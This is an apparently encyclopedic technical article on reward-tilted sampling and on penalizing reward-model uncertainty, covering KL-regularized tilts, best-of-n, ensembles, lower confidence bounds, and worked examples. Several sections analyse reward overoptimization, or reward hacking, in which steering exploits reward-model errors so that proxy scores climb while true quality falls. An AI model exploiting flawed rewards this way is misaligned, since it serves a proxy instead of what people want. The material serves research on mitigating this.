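# Pessimistic and uncertainty-penalized rewards in reward-tilted sampling

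## Reward-tilted sampling and the trouble with a single reward estimate

Reward-tilted sampling steers a language model without retraining it. It reweights the model's possible responses so that those with a high score on some measure of quality come out more often. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained on human judgements to predict which responses people like. Because the reward model makes mistakes, favoring high scores also favors responses whose scores are too high. Pessimistic or uncertainty-penalized rewards are meant to guard against this by lowering each score, with the largest reductions where the evidence for the score is weakest.

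### The tilt and what it maximizes

Call the language model before steering the reference model, and write p0(y) for the probability that it gives the response y to some fixed prompt. Let r(y) be the reward of that response. The reward tilt is the distribution

p(y) = p0(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(y) exp(β r(y)) over all possible responses.

β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0, the tilted distribution is the reference model. At β = 1, if one response's reward is a point higher than another's, the tilt multiplies its probability relative to the other by e, about 2.7; at β = 2, the factor is 7.4. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) note in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* that as β grows without limit, the tilt becomes plain reward maximization over whatever the reference model can produce.

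The exponential form is the exact solution of a trade-off between reward and change. The usual measure of change is the KL divergence, KL(q‖p0) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p0(y)), which is zero when q and p0 coincide and grows, in units called nats, as they part. Among all distributions q, the reward tilt maximizes

E_q[r(y)] − (1/β) KL(q‖p0).

The proof takes two lines. The definition of the tilt, after taking logarithms, gives β r(y) = log(p(y)/p0(y)) + log Z. Putting this in place of the reward yields, for any q,

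β E_q[r(y)] − KL(q‖p0) = log Z − KL(q‖p).

Since log Z does not depend on q, and KL(q‖p) is never negative and is zero only when q = p, the best choice is q = p. At this optimum, expected reward increases with divergence from the base distribution at a rate of 1/β per nat.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(β r(y)) as the evidence. (They write β for the reciprocal, so a large β in their formulas means weak steering.) They also show that without the KL term, the optimum puts all probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect, and the model loses its variety. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give another reason for the term that matters more for this subject.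 It stops the steered model from producing text too unlike the reward model's training data.

### Sampling from it in practice

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that even drawing the next token from the exact tilt would require a sum over all continuations of the text so far. Practical methods instead draw a handful of complete responses from the reference model and choose among them. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and returns the i-th with probability proportional to exp(β r(y_i)). Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Verdun and co-authors that the KL divergence between the exact tilt and this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

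Best-of-n is the simpler and older method: draw n responses and return the one with the highest score. It has no β, and n sets the pressure instead. Its KL divergence from the reference model is at most

log n − (n−1)/n.

This follows from ranking each response by u, the fraction of the reference model's output that scores below it. If no two responses tie, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws then has density n u^(n−1), and the KL divergence of that density from the uniform one is exactly the expression above. It comes to 1.84 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000, so each additional nat requires almost three times as many responses. The experiments in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) stopped at n = 12,500, about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers for 1,000 prompts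 took roughly 700 hours on an A100 GPU.

The formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved the bound in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and showed that it isn't always exact, using an example with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n approaches always returning the better output, so its divergence from the reference model never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the n draws rarely include the same response twice, as with long texts and moderate n. Mroueh (2024) derived the same bound in a more general setting in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

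### Where the reward comes from

People find it hard to give a text a number and easier to say which of two texts is better, so developers train reward models on pairwise choices. Stiennon and colleagues collected human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, 64,832 of which they published. They took a language model, added an output layer that produces a single number, and adjusted the network to minimize the average of

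−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Here x is the post, y⁺ the summary the human labeller chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. The loss is based on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which a person picks y⁺ over y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being chosen over it, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. This gives β a natural unit, because at β = 1 the tilt multiplies the odds of sampling one response rather than another by the reward model's predicted odds that a person would prefer it.

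The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant C(x) to all the scores for a prompt x leaves the fit to the data unchanged. The constant has no effect on tilting with one reward model, because the factor exp(β C(x)) appears in both the numerator and Z and cancels. It has no effect on best-of-n either, which depends only on the order of the scores. It does matter when several reward models are combined. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) observe in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum or median of several scores is meaningless if each model has a different constant. They add a small term to the training loss that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

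If raters tend to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition for such scores to exist: the log odds must sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Developers fit Bradley-Terry scores whether or not this condition holds. Even a good fit doesn't prove that the reward is good. If raters habitually prefer familiar formats or concise answers, Bradley-Terry scores can represent that habit perfectly, and the fitted reward includes it along with their considered judgement.

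After training, the developer has a point estimate of the reward for each response, with no measure of how far off it may be.

### Why high scores are too high

Even if each estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will on average be worth less than estimated, as Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, which EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are each worth zero, and their estimates have independent noise with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate overstates its option's value by 0.85 on average.

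Usually the options do differ, and part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the overestimate when true values and noise are both Gaussian. If the measured values of K candidates have standard deviation s, the winner's measured value exceeds its true value by (1 − h²) s κ on average, where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws and h² is the share of the measured variance that comes from real differences. For the three worthless options, h² = 0. More candidates make κ larger, which increases the overestimate.

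The true value that a reward model estimates can't be measured in practice, because people would have to judge tens of thousands of responses to every prompt. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for human raters, a design that most later experiments copy. They called its score the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth for validation, and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimized against a proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. That decline is overoptimization, also called reward hacking. For best-of-n, the gold reward followed the curve d(a − b d), where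 d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. They chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward declined more gently. They acknowledge that the gold reward is itself a model, so the experiments cannot detect any difference between what raters mark as better and what people actually want.

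For the gold reward to fall, the proxy's errors must grow in the region the optimizer moves towards. Noise of the same size on every response is not enough. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, a response's expected gold reward rises linearly with its proxy score, with slope Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)). More optimization then never lowers the expected gold reward, and with equal variances it rises half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the shift away from the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the proxy keeps rewarding length even where it has stopped helping. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a simple example outside language models, in which a linear model fits the past data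 arbitrarily well, but the option with its highest prediction is worth zero, because the model's past accuracy came almost entirely from other options.

How far it pays to push therefore depends on how much preference data stands behind the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, put a ceiling on the gain. If gold rewards are independent Gaussian values with standard deviation s, if a fraction f of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, and if the data hold M comparisons, then no method that stays within K nats of the reference model can raise the expected gold reward by more than

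s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2fM)}).

The K part is the familiar penalty for divergence. The M part comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The largest of N independent Gaussian values with standard deviation s is at most about s√(2 log N) above the mean. Once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, further steering gains nothing.

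Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, raising M from 600 to 300,000 and drawing 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. For the smallest proxy, peak gold reward closely followed √log M under both best-of-n (R² of 0.992) and a direct exponential tilt (0.991). A plain log M fitted nearly as well at that size, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √log M rises by only 40%. The Gaussian model leaves out the structure that makes rewards predictable from one response to the next, which is what a reward model is trained to learn. Its ceiling therefore describes an idealized case that happens to match the measured trend.

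### A worked example

An invented example with one prompt and four possible responses shows the mechanism. The table lists each response's probability under the reference model, its estimated reward with the estimate's standard deviation, its true reward, and its probability under the tilt at β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Estimated reward | Standard deviation | True reward | Tilted probability (β = 1) |
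|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.05 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0.53 |

The last column is calculated by multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of the estimated reward, then dividing by the sum of these weights. The weights are 0.50, 0.82, 1.11 and 2.73, which sum to Z = 5.15. The probability of response D rises from 5% under the reference model to 53%. The expected estimated reward rises from 0.80 to 2.71, but the expected true reward falls from 0.50 to −0.47, so the tilted model is worse than the reference model. This happens even though the tilted distribution's KL divergence from the reference is only 1.07 nats. If the estimate for D had been right, the same tilt would have given D a probability of 0.3% and an expected true reward of 1.24.

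Best-of-n runs into the same trouble by degrees. With two draws D wins about 10% of the time, and the expected true reward improves to 0.72. With sixteen draws D wins 56% of the time and the true reward is −0.27. (The exact KL divergence there is 1.70 nats, under the bound of 1.84.)

The estimates for A, B and C are exactly right, so all the harm comes from a single large error on D, a rare response. D's estimate is off by six points, or three of its own standard deviations. The example is convenient in that D also has the largest standard deviation, but a point-estimate tilt ignores the standard deviations.

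The obvious way to use the standard deviations is to subtract a multiple of each one from its estimate before tilting, which turns the estimate into a lower confidence bound. In practice, the standard deviations often come from the spread of scores among several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues remark that staying close to the reference model can limit reward hacking but does not directly address the reward model's errors, and that a developer wants to move away from the reference model wherever an improvement is certain. On that view, the penalty should do something that lowering β cannot, since a lower β shrinks every reward alike. But in the example, two draws did better than sixteen without any knowledge of the standard deviations. So the questions are whether penalizing uncertainty repairs the tilt and whether lowering β would do as well.

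## How a cautious reward changes the tilted distribution

Suppose each response y has an estimated reward μ(y) and a spread σ(y) that measures the uncertainty of the estimate. Most researchers get both from an ensemble of reward models for the same task, using the mean of the models' scores as μ and their standard deviation as σ. A cautious reward combines μ and σ into one score, which replaces the point estimate in the tilt. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that the tilt is optimal for any score, so tilting by a cautious reward still gives the best trade-off between that reward and divergence from the reference model.

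### The replacement rewards

Write r_1(y), …, r_K(y) for the scores that the K ensemble members give to y. The main replacements for a single score are:

- the minimum, min_i r_i(y)
- the lower confidence bound, μ(y) − λσ(y), where λ is the penalty weight
- the variance penalty, μ(y) − λσ²(y)
- the median of the members' scores
- a low quantile, such as the value that the reward has a 95% chance of exceeding

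Coste and colleagues test the minimum score in an ensemble, which prevents overestimation as long as at least one member does not overestimate. The mean lacks this protection because one inflated score can raise it. The minimum also needs no tuning, but they warn that it can reduce performance because it is so conservative. They also test a variance penalty, which lowers the score where members disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues instead subtract one standard deviation, and also try the median. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies both the standard-deviation and the variance penalty to a single reward model with a Gaussian distribution over its score.

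For a Gaussian reward, μ − 2σ is the 2.3% quantile. If the members' scores are independent Gaussian draws, their minimum lies on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three members, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. Adding members therefore lowers the expected minimum, whereas μ − λσ converges to a fixed value.

If all the scores double, the standard-deviation penalty λσ doubles, but the variance penalty λσ² quadruples. For the same λ, the variance penalty is the smaller of the two where σ is below 1 and the larger where σ is above 1. So a λ that works for one reward model may be far too strong for another with a wider range of scores.

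The table applies the rules to two invented ensembles of five. Both have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the same as response D in the worked example.

| Rule | Scores 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | Scores 3, 3, 3, 3, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 3 |
| Median | 5 | 3 |
| μ − 2σ | 0 | 0 |
| μ − 0.5σ² | 2 | 2 |

If one member gives a very low score, the minimum drops to 0, but the median is above the mean because it ignores the only warning. If one member gives a very high score, the median and the minimum both ignore it, while μ − 2σ falls below every member's score. The standard deviation is the same in both cases, so penalties based on it don't distinguish them.

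### What the penalty does to the probabilities

Putting the lower confidence bound into the tilt gives

p(y) ∝ p0(y) exp(β(μ(y) − λσ(y))) = p0(y) exp(βμ(y)) × exp(−βλσ(y)).

The penalized tilt is the point-estimate tilt multiplied by exp(−βλσ(y)) and renormalized. Equivalently, it is an ordinary tilt by μ, starting from a reference model whose uncertain responses are already down-weighted by this factor. Only differences in σ between responses matter, because a constant σ cancels in the normalization.

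In the worked example, with β = 1 and λ = 2, the factor is 0.67 for A, 0.55 for B, 0.37 for C and 0.018 for D. Their new scores are −0.4, 0.4, 1 and 0.

| Response | Tilt by μ | Tilt by μ − 2σ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.33 | 2 |
| D | 0.53 | 0.04 | −2 |

The expected true reward rises from −0.47 to 0.94, compared with 0.50 for the reference model and 1.24 for a tilt by the true reward. When samples are ranked by the new scores, best-of-16 returns C 93% of the time, and its expected true reward rises even more, from −0.27 to 1.93.

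The penalized tilt is also closer to the reference model, at 0.15 nats against 1.07 for the point-estimate tilt, so some of the gain may come from steering less, which a lower β would also achieve. The regret formula in *How to post-train on a surrogate* accounts for both reward and divergence. If h is the true reward and p_h the tilt by it, any distribution q falls short of the best possible value of E_q[h] − (1/β) KL(q‖p0) by exactly (1/β) KL(q‖p_h). The shortfall is 2.43 for the point-estimate tilt, 0.39 for the reference model and 0.10 for the penalized tilt.

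These results depend on D having a large spread. If the ensemble members had all given D similarly inflated scores, with σ = 0.2, the penalized tilt would give D a probability of 61%, higher than without the penalty, because the penalty would reduce the rewards of B and C more than D's.

One way to choose λ is to set a limit on average uncertainty and find the λ that meets it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does this for a safety cost c(y), tilting by r − λc, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier of a limit on the average cost. The same algebra works with σ in place of c. The derivative of (1/β) log Z with respect to λ is minus the tilted model's average σ, so the developer can raise λ until that average meets the limit. In the example, the average σ is 1.23 without a penalty and 0.41 at λ = 2, close to the reference model's 0.37.

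*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) divides the estimated reward by its variance instead of subtracting a penalty. It limits the divergence E_q[σ² log(q/p0)], which weights uncertain responses more heavily, and derives a tilt by μ(y)/σ²(y), a ratio it compares to the Sharpe ratio in finance. Dividing by a large variance pulls scores towards zero, so it raises the score of an uncertain response with a negative estimate. Adding a constant to all the rewards also changes the result. The derivation has a gap as well, because one step divides the objective by σ² inside the expectation, which changes the problem. Solving the problem as stated gives q(y) = p0(y) exp(β(μ(y) − c)/σ²(y) − 1), where c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

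### Averaging before or after the exponential

A Bayesian reward model gives each response a posterior distribution over its reward, which combines prior assumptions with the preference data. The tilt requires one number per response, and the effect of the uncertainty depends on when we average over the posterior.

The simplest choice is to average the reward over the posterior and then tilt. Expected reward is linear in r, so averaging the objective E_q[r] − (1/β) KL(q‖p0) over the posterior gives E_q[μ] − (1/β) KL(q‖p0), where μ is the posterior mean. The distribution that maximizes this is p0 tilted by μ, so the posterior's spread has no effect on it.

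Averaging the exponential weights instead favors uncertain responses. For a Gaussian reward, E[exp(βr)] = exp(βμ + β²σ²/2), so the weights become p0(y) exp(β(μ + βσ²/2)) and each response gets a bonus of βσ²/2 for its uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula from Bayes' rule by treating exp(βr) as the probability that a response is "optimal" and averaging over r. The bonus arises because the exponential grows so fast that the upper tail of the posterior dominates the average. Averaging the unnormalized weights is equivalent to tilting by each complete reward function in the posterior and mixing the tilted distributions in proportion to their normalizing constants Z, so the reward functions that rate the responses highest count the most. Mixing the normalized distributions without the Z weighting would remove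 the bonus. In the example, if A, B and C had exact rewards, D would then have a probability of about 52%, close to the 53% from tilting by the mean.

To make uncertainty count against a response, the exponent has to be negative. The entropic value is

−(1/α) log E[exp(−α r)],

which for a Gaussian equals μ − ασ²/2. Hahami and colleagues derive it from an imaginary opponent who may replace the posterior with a worse distribution Q at a price of (1/α) KL(Q‖posterior). For a Gaussian, the opponent's best move is to shift the mean down by ασ². The shift costs ασ²/2, so the developer ends up with μ − ασ² + ασ²/2 = μ − ασ²/2.

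The table compares the choices in the running example, with α = β = 1.

| Score in the exponent | D's score | Probability of D | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ + σ²/2 (average the exponentials) | 6 | 0.89 | −1.62 |
| μ (average the rewards) | 4 | 0.53 | −0.47 |
| μ − σ²/2 (entropic value) | 2 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| μ − 2σ (lower confidence bound) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

The entropic value connects several of the rules for ensembles. It approaches the mean as α goes to zero and the minimum as α grows without limit. Between these limits, for a Gaussian, it equals the variance-penalized mean with λ = α/2. Hahami and colleagues set α = β, which fixes the penalty weight at β/2 and leaves nothing to tune, and they call this a principled default. But they acknowledge that the two need not be equal, because β controls how far the model may move from the reference, while α reflects how much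 protection the developer wants against reward errors. The default is therefore convenient, but the derivation doesn't require it. Setting α = β also strengthens the penalty as steering increases, since the penalty factor becomes exp(−β²σ²/2).

The Gaussian formula can be very inaccurate for a real ensemble. For scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0, the exact entropic value at α = 1 is 1.58 and the formula gives 2. At α = 3 the exact value is 0.54, but the formula gives −2, lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure with ten members, two of which score a suspect response low. The exact value also distinguishes the first ensemble from one with scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8, whose exact value is 3.22 at α = 1, while the standard deviation is the same for both. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian formula for small ensembles. The exact expression is sensitive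 to a single low score, and with few members it is too high on average. The Gaussian formula is also imprecise with few members, since the variance of five scores has a typical error of about 71%.

### Why go below the mean at all

The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with thirty worthless options, where the winner's estimate is too high by about twice the standard deviation of the noise. Smith and Winkler correct for this by putting a prior on the true values and ranking the options by posterior mean, although subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty might seem the obvious remedy.

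Suppose a reward model measures a reward as v, with noise of variance s², and that true rewards have a Gaussian prior with mean m and variance t². The posterior mean is

v − (v − m) s²/(s² + t²).

Shrinking scores towards their average lowers a high, noisy score a lot, leaves an average score alone and raises a low one. A commenter on the same post gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One has a reliable label of 50. The other nine have very noisy labels, the highest of them 60, but each contains 45 coins. Estimating the noise and shrinking the nine labels towards their average brings the 60 down to about 49, so the chooser takes the reliable box. Without the correction, the chooser takes the box labelled 60 and gets only 45 coins. Under another post, *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, a commenter cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu for the general point that picking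 the highest estimate can predictably lead to the wrong option when some estimates are much less reliable than others.

If the posterior is correct, selection causes no bias. The choice depends only on the data, so the chosen response's expected reward given the data is its posterior mean μ(y), however many candidates there were. Subtracting λσ then adjusts a second time for uncertainty that the mean already reflects, which lowers the expected reward. In the example, if D's true mean reward were 4, the penalty would reduce the tilted distribution's expected reward from 2.71 to 1.18. With the KL term included, the penalty helps only if the probability that D's mean reward is −2 rather than 4 exceeds about 21%. A Gaussian posterior with mean 4 and standard deviation 2 gives a probability of 0.13% to values of −2 or less. So the penalty helps in the example because the stated posterior is badly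 wrong about D.

That is the strongest practical reason for going below the mean. Abram Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning avoids this kind of selection error, but withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* According to the *AISC team report*, the ideal posterior is unattainable because priors are hard to specify, exact computation may be impossible, and optimization pushes towards options about which the designers have little data, where the answer depends mostly on the prior. A penalty on σ is a crude correction that works if the posterior's errors are largest where its stated uncertainty is largest. The developer has to test whether this holds for the reward model.

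A developer might also be averse to risk, because a terrible response does more harm than an excellent one does good. The entropic value is the certain reward that a person with utility −exp(−αr) would accept in place of the uncertain one, so α measures the strength of this aversion. Risk aversion justifies a penalty even when the posterior is perfect, but the developer should then base the size of the penalty on the harm that bad responses do, not tune λ until some average score improves.

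Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, argue that penalizing uncertainty can be wrong even for a cautious decision-maker. They study how to choose among options using a fixed dataset, and measure regret, the gap between the chosen option's reward and the best available reward. They prove that penalizing uncertainty increases regret even in very simple problems, because an uncertain option may turn out to be excellent. For example, if two options have independent Gaussian rewards, the difference between the rewards has the same standard deviation whichever option is chosen, so the option with the higher mean always has the smaller regret. Whether to penalize uncertainty therefore depends on whether the developer is more worried about getting a bad response or missing an excellent one.

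The remaining argument needs no posterior. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) both start from the failure of the option with the highest average in past data. An option that appears only a few times in the data can have the highest average by luck. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* instead picks the option with the highest r̂(a) − b(a), where r̂(a) is the average and b(a) is a margin that shrinks as data on a accumulate. Suppose the margins are wide enough that every average is within b(a) of the truth. Then for the chosen option â and the truly best option a*,

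r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a*) − b(a*) ≥ r(a*) − 2b(a*).

The loss depends only on how well the data cover the best option, even if they contain little about many others. Picking the option with the highest average gives a weaker guarantee, a loss of at most b(a*) + b(â), and b(â) can be very large. However, guaranteed margins are wide. One method that Petrik and colleagues use for comparison multiplies the standard deviation by √(5d log(1/δ)), where d is the number of parameters in the reward and δ is the allowed chance of failure. For ten parameters and δ = 5%, the margin is about twelve standard deviations.

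In a sense, the KL term already protects against a worst case. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) shows that it has the same effect as an opponent who perturbs the rewards. The perturbation for response y, (1/β) log(q(y)/p0(y)), depends only on how much steering has raised the response's probability, while the penalty on σ depends only on the evidence for the response's reward.

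### The minimum for each response or for the whole distribution

Taking the minimum separately for each response means that different members can set the scores of different responses. If one of the members is the true reward, this is too cautious, because no single member gives all of those low scores.

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an extreme case in which each reward function labels a response good (1) or bad (0), and the cautious reward is the minimum over all the reward functions that remain plausible after seeing the data. If no response is good according to every plausible function, all responses score 0 and the tilt returns the reference model. In another of the paper's examples, the minimum identifies a good response because all the plausible functions agree that it is good.

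The alternative is to choose a distribution q that does as well as possible under whichever member rates it lowest overall:

max_q min_i E_q[r_i(y)] − (1/β) KL(q‖p0).

The lowest of K numbers is also the lowest weighted average of them. So the minimum over members can become a minimum over weights w_1, …, w_K that are non-negative and sum to one. The objective is linear in the weights and concave in q, and under those conditions the minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to trade places. For fixed weights, the best q is the familiar tilt, with the weighted average of the members as its reward, and the value of the objective is (1/β) log E_p0[exp(β Σ w_i r_i(y))]. The worst-case weights w* minimize this expression, and the solution is

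p(y) ∝ p0(y) exp(β Σ w*_i r_i(y)).

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) use this result in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* to balance separate goals such as helpfulness and safety, but the algebra is identical for several estimates of one reward. Finding the weights is a convex problem, so gradient descent can solve it. They find that the weights equalize the expected rewards across the goals, and that a large β puts most of the weight on one goal.

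Tilting by the minimum reward can give a different distribution from the max-min solution. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference model, and member 1 scores them 4, 0 and 1 while member 2 scores them 0, 4 and 1. The minimum rewards are 0, 0 and 1, so at β = 1 the tilt puts 58% on the third response, and the expected reward is 1.42 under either member. The max-min solution weights the members equally, which gives average rewards of 2, 2 and 1. It puts 42% on each of the first two responses. Because each member scores one of these highly, the expected reward is 1.84 under either member, with less divergence from the reference model.

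However, a weighted average only dilutes errors. Suppose each of five members overrates a different bad response by 5 points. Equal weights leave each bad response 1 point too high, while the per-response minimum removes every error. If one member gives the lowest score to every response, the max-min solution and the per-response minimum agree. The max-min solution therefore suits uncertainty about which of several coherent reward functions is true, and the per-response minimum suits isolated mistakes by individual members. The max-min solution also takes more work, because its weights depend on the prompt and the reference model and have to be estimated from samples, whereas the per-response minimum needs only that response's scores.

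### Why the members need a common zero

Bradley-Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant in each member's scores. In the mean, these constants add the same number to every response's score, which cancels in the tilt, but they can change which response the minimum or the penalized mean favors. Suppose member 1 scores two responses 2 and 0, and member 2 scores them 0 and 2. Both responses have a minimum of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Adding 10 to all of member 2's scores doesn't change its preferences, but the minimums become 2 and 0, which are member 1's scores, and the standard deviations become 4 and 6. The minimum and the penalized mean now both favor the first response, although the members' preferences are as evenly split as before.

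The max-min solution has the same problem, because a member with a very low constant has the lowest expected reward for any q and so gets all the weight.

One fix is the training term that Eisenstein and colleagues add to pull scores towards zero. They note that models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a text is toxic, don't need this term because the labels already determine where zero lies. For finished models, a developer can subtract each member's average score over a sample of the reference model's responses to the same prompt. The spread then measures disagreement about how much better a response is than the reference model's typical output, which is the comparison that matters for steering. Subtracting the average doesn't correct differences in scale, so a member whose scores range more widely than the others' still contributes more to the standard deviation and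 often sets the minimum.

### Sampling with the new score

The samplers for an ordinary tilt also work with the cautious score f(y) in place of the reward. The simplest draws many responses from the reference model and weights each by exp(β f(y)), as Aouad and colleagues did with a point estimate. A developer can add a penalty by multiplying each existing weight by exp(−βλσ(y)), and can therefore try many values of λ without generating new text. A penalty can also make the weights more even. In the worked example, 8,192 weighted responses are equivalent to about 1,360 equally weighted ones under the point estimate and about 6,150 under μ − 2σ.

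Rejection sampling gives exact draws from the tilt if the score has a known upper limit B. The sampler proposes a response from the reference model and accepts it with probability exp(β(f(y) − B)), repeating until it accepts one. On average this takes exp(βB)/Z proposals. With the highest possible score as B, the example needs 10.6 proposals under the point estimate and 2.2 under the penalized score. The old limit remains valid after the penalty, which only lowers scores, but keeping it would raise the number to 44. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, cut the number of proposals by learning limits that adapt to each stage of generation, in exchange for a small error. (They abbreviate their method as LCB, which has nothing to do with lower confidence bounds.)

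The main added computation comes from scoring every response K times, once per ensemble member. For the largest best-of-n runs of Coste and colleagues, an ensemble of five needs 62.5 million evaluations. When the reward model is as large as the language model, scoring a response takes about as much computation as generating it, so going from one member to five roughly triples the total for generation and scoring. Smaller members take proportionally less computation, and an ensemble whose members share most of their network takes little more than a single model.

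Steering in the middle of a response is harder. Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial responses in parallel, and at intervals copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. For that it needs a value for each unfinished text. Madhow and colleagues set out the known result that the exact tilt requires the soft value,

v(prefix) = (1/β) log E[exp(β f(y)) | prefix],

where the average runs over the ways the reference model might finish the text. The chance of each next token is then its reference probability multiplied by exp(β v), with v taken after adding that token. For a cautious score, f must already include the penalty for each finished response.

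Estimating each member's expected reward for the prefix and penalizing the spread of those estimates can give too small a penalty, because disagreements about individual endings can cancel in the averages. Suppose a prefix has two equally likely endings, which member 1 scores 4 and 0 and member 2 scores 0 and 4. Both members expect a reward of 2 from the prefix, so their estimates have no spread. But each finished response has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so with λ = 1 both responses get a reward of 0, and the soft value of the prefix is 0 for any β. In general, the spread of the averages never exceeds the average spread, and the minimum of the averages is never below the average minimum.

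Son and colleagues avoid a separate penalty by computing max-min weights directly from each goal's expected value at each block of text. These weights solve a max-min problem for the next block, which differs from tilting by the minimum score of the finished response. To target that tilt, a developer can score complete responses with the ensemble, combine each response's scores into f(y), and train a single value function to predict the average of exp(β f(y)) from the prefix. The ensemble then runs only while collecting training data, and steering needs one value estimate for each candidate continuation.

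## Where the uncertainty estimate comes from

An uncertainty penalty needs a spread σ(y) for every candidate response, including those unlike anything the raters compared. Developers can get one by training several reward models, by doing a Bayesian calculation on a single reward model, by training a model to predict its own variance, or by measuring how unusual a response is. These estimates aren't interchangeable, because some measure missing data, some measure noise in the labels, and some measure neither.

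### Missing data and noisy labels

Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data and shrinks as data accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data do not reduce it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimators for reward models by researchers at ETH Zurich, applies the standard decomposition to preference labels. Let Y be 1 if a rater picks the first of two responses and 0 otherwise, and let θ be the reward model's parameters, whose true values are unknown. Then

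Var[Y] = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | θ]).

The first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric. Suppose two equally plausible reward models both predict that a rater will pick the first response 50% of the time. The total variance is 0.25, all of it aleatoric. If one model instead predicts 10% and the other 90%, the average prediction and the total variance stay the same, but 0.16 of the variance is epistemic. Labelling more pairs would show which model is right.

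A pessimistic tilt needs the epistemic part of the uncertainty, because it guards against the risk that the reward estimate is wrong. An even split among raters over two responses does not create this risk, because in the Bradley-Terry model it means the rewards are equal, so the developer loses nothing by returning either response. The model also assumes that each response has one fixed reward and that all the randomness is in the rater's choice. *RewardUQ* points out that, under this assumption, any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic.

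### Ensembles of whole reward models

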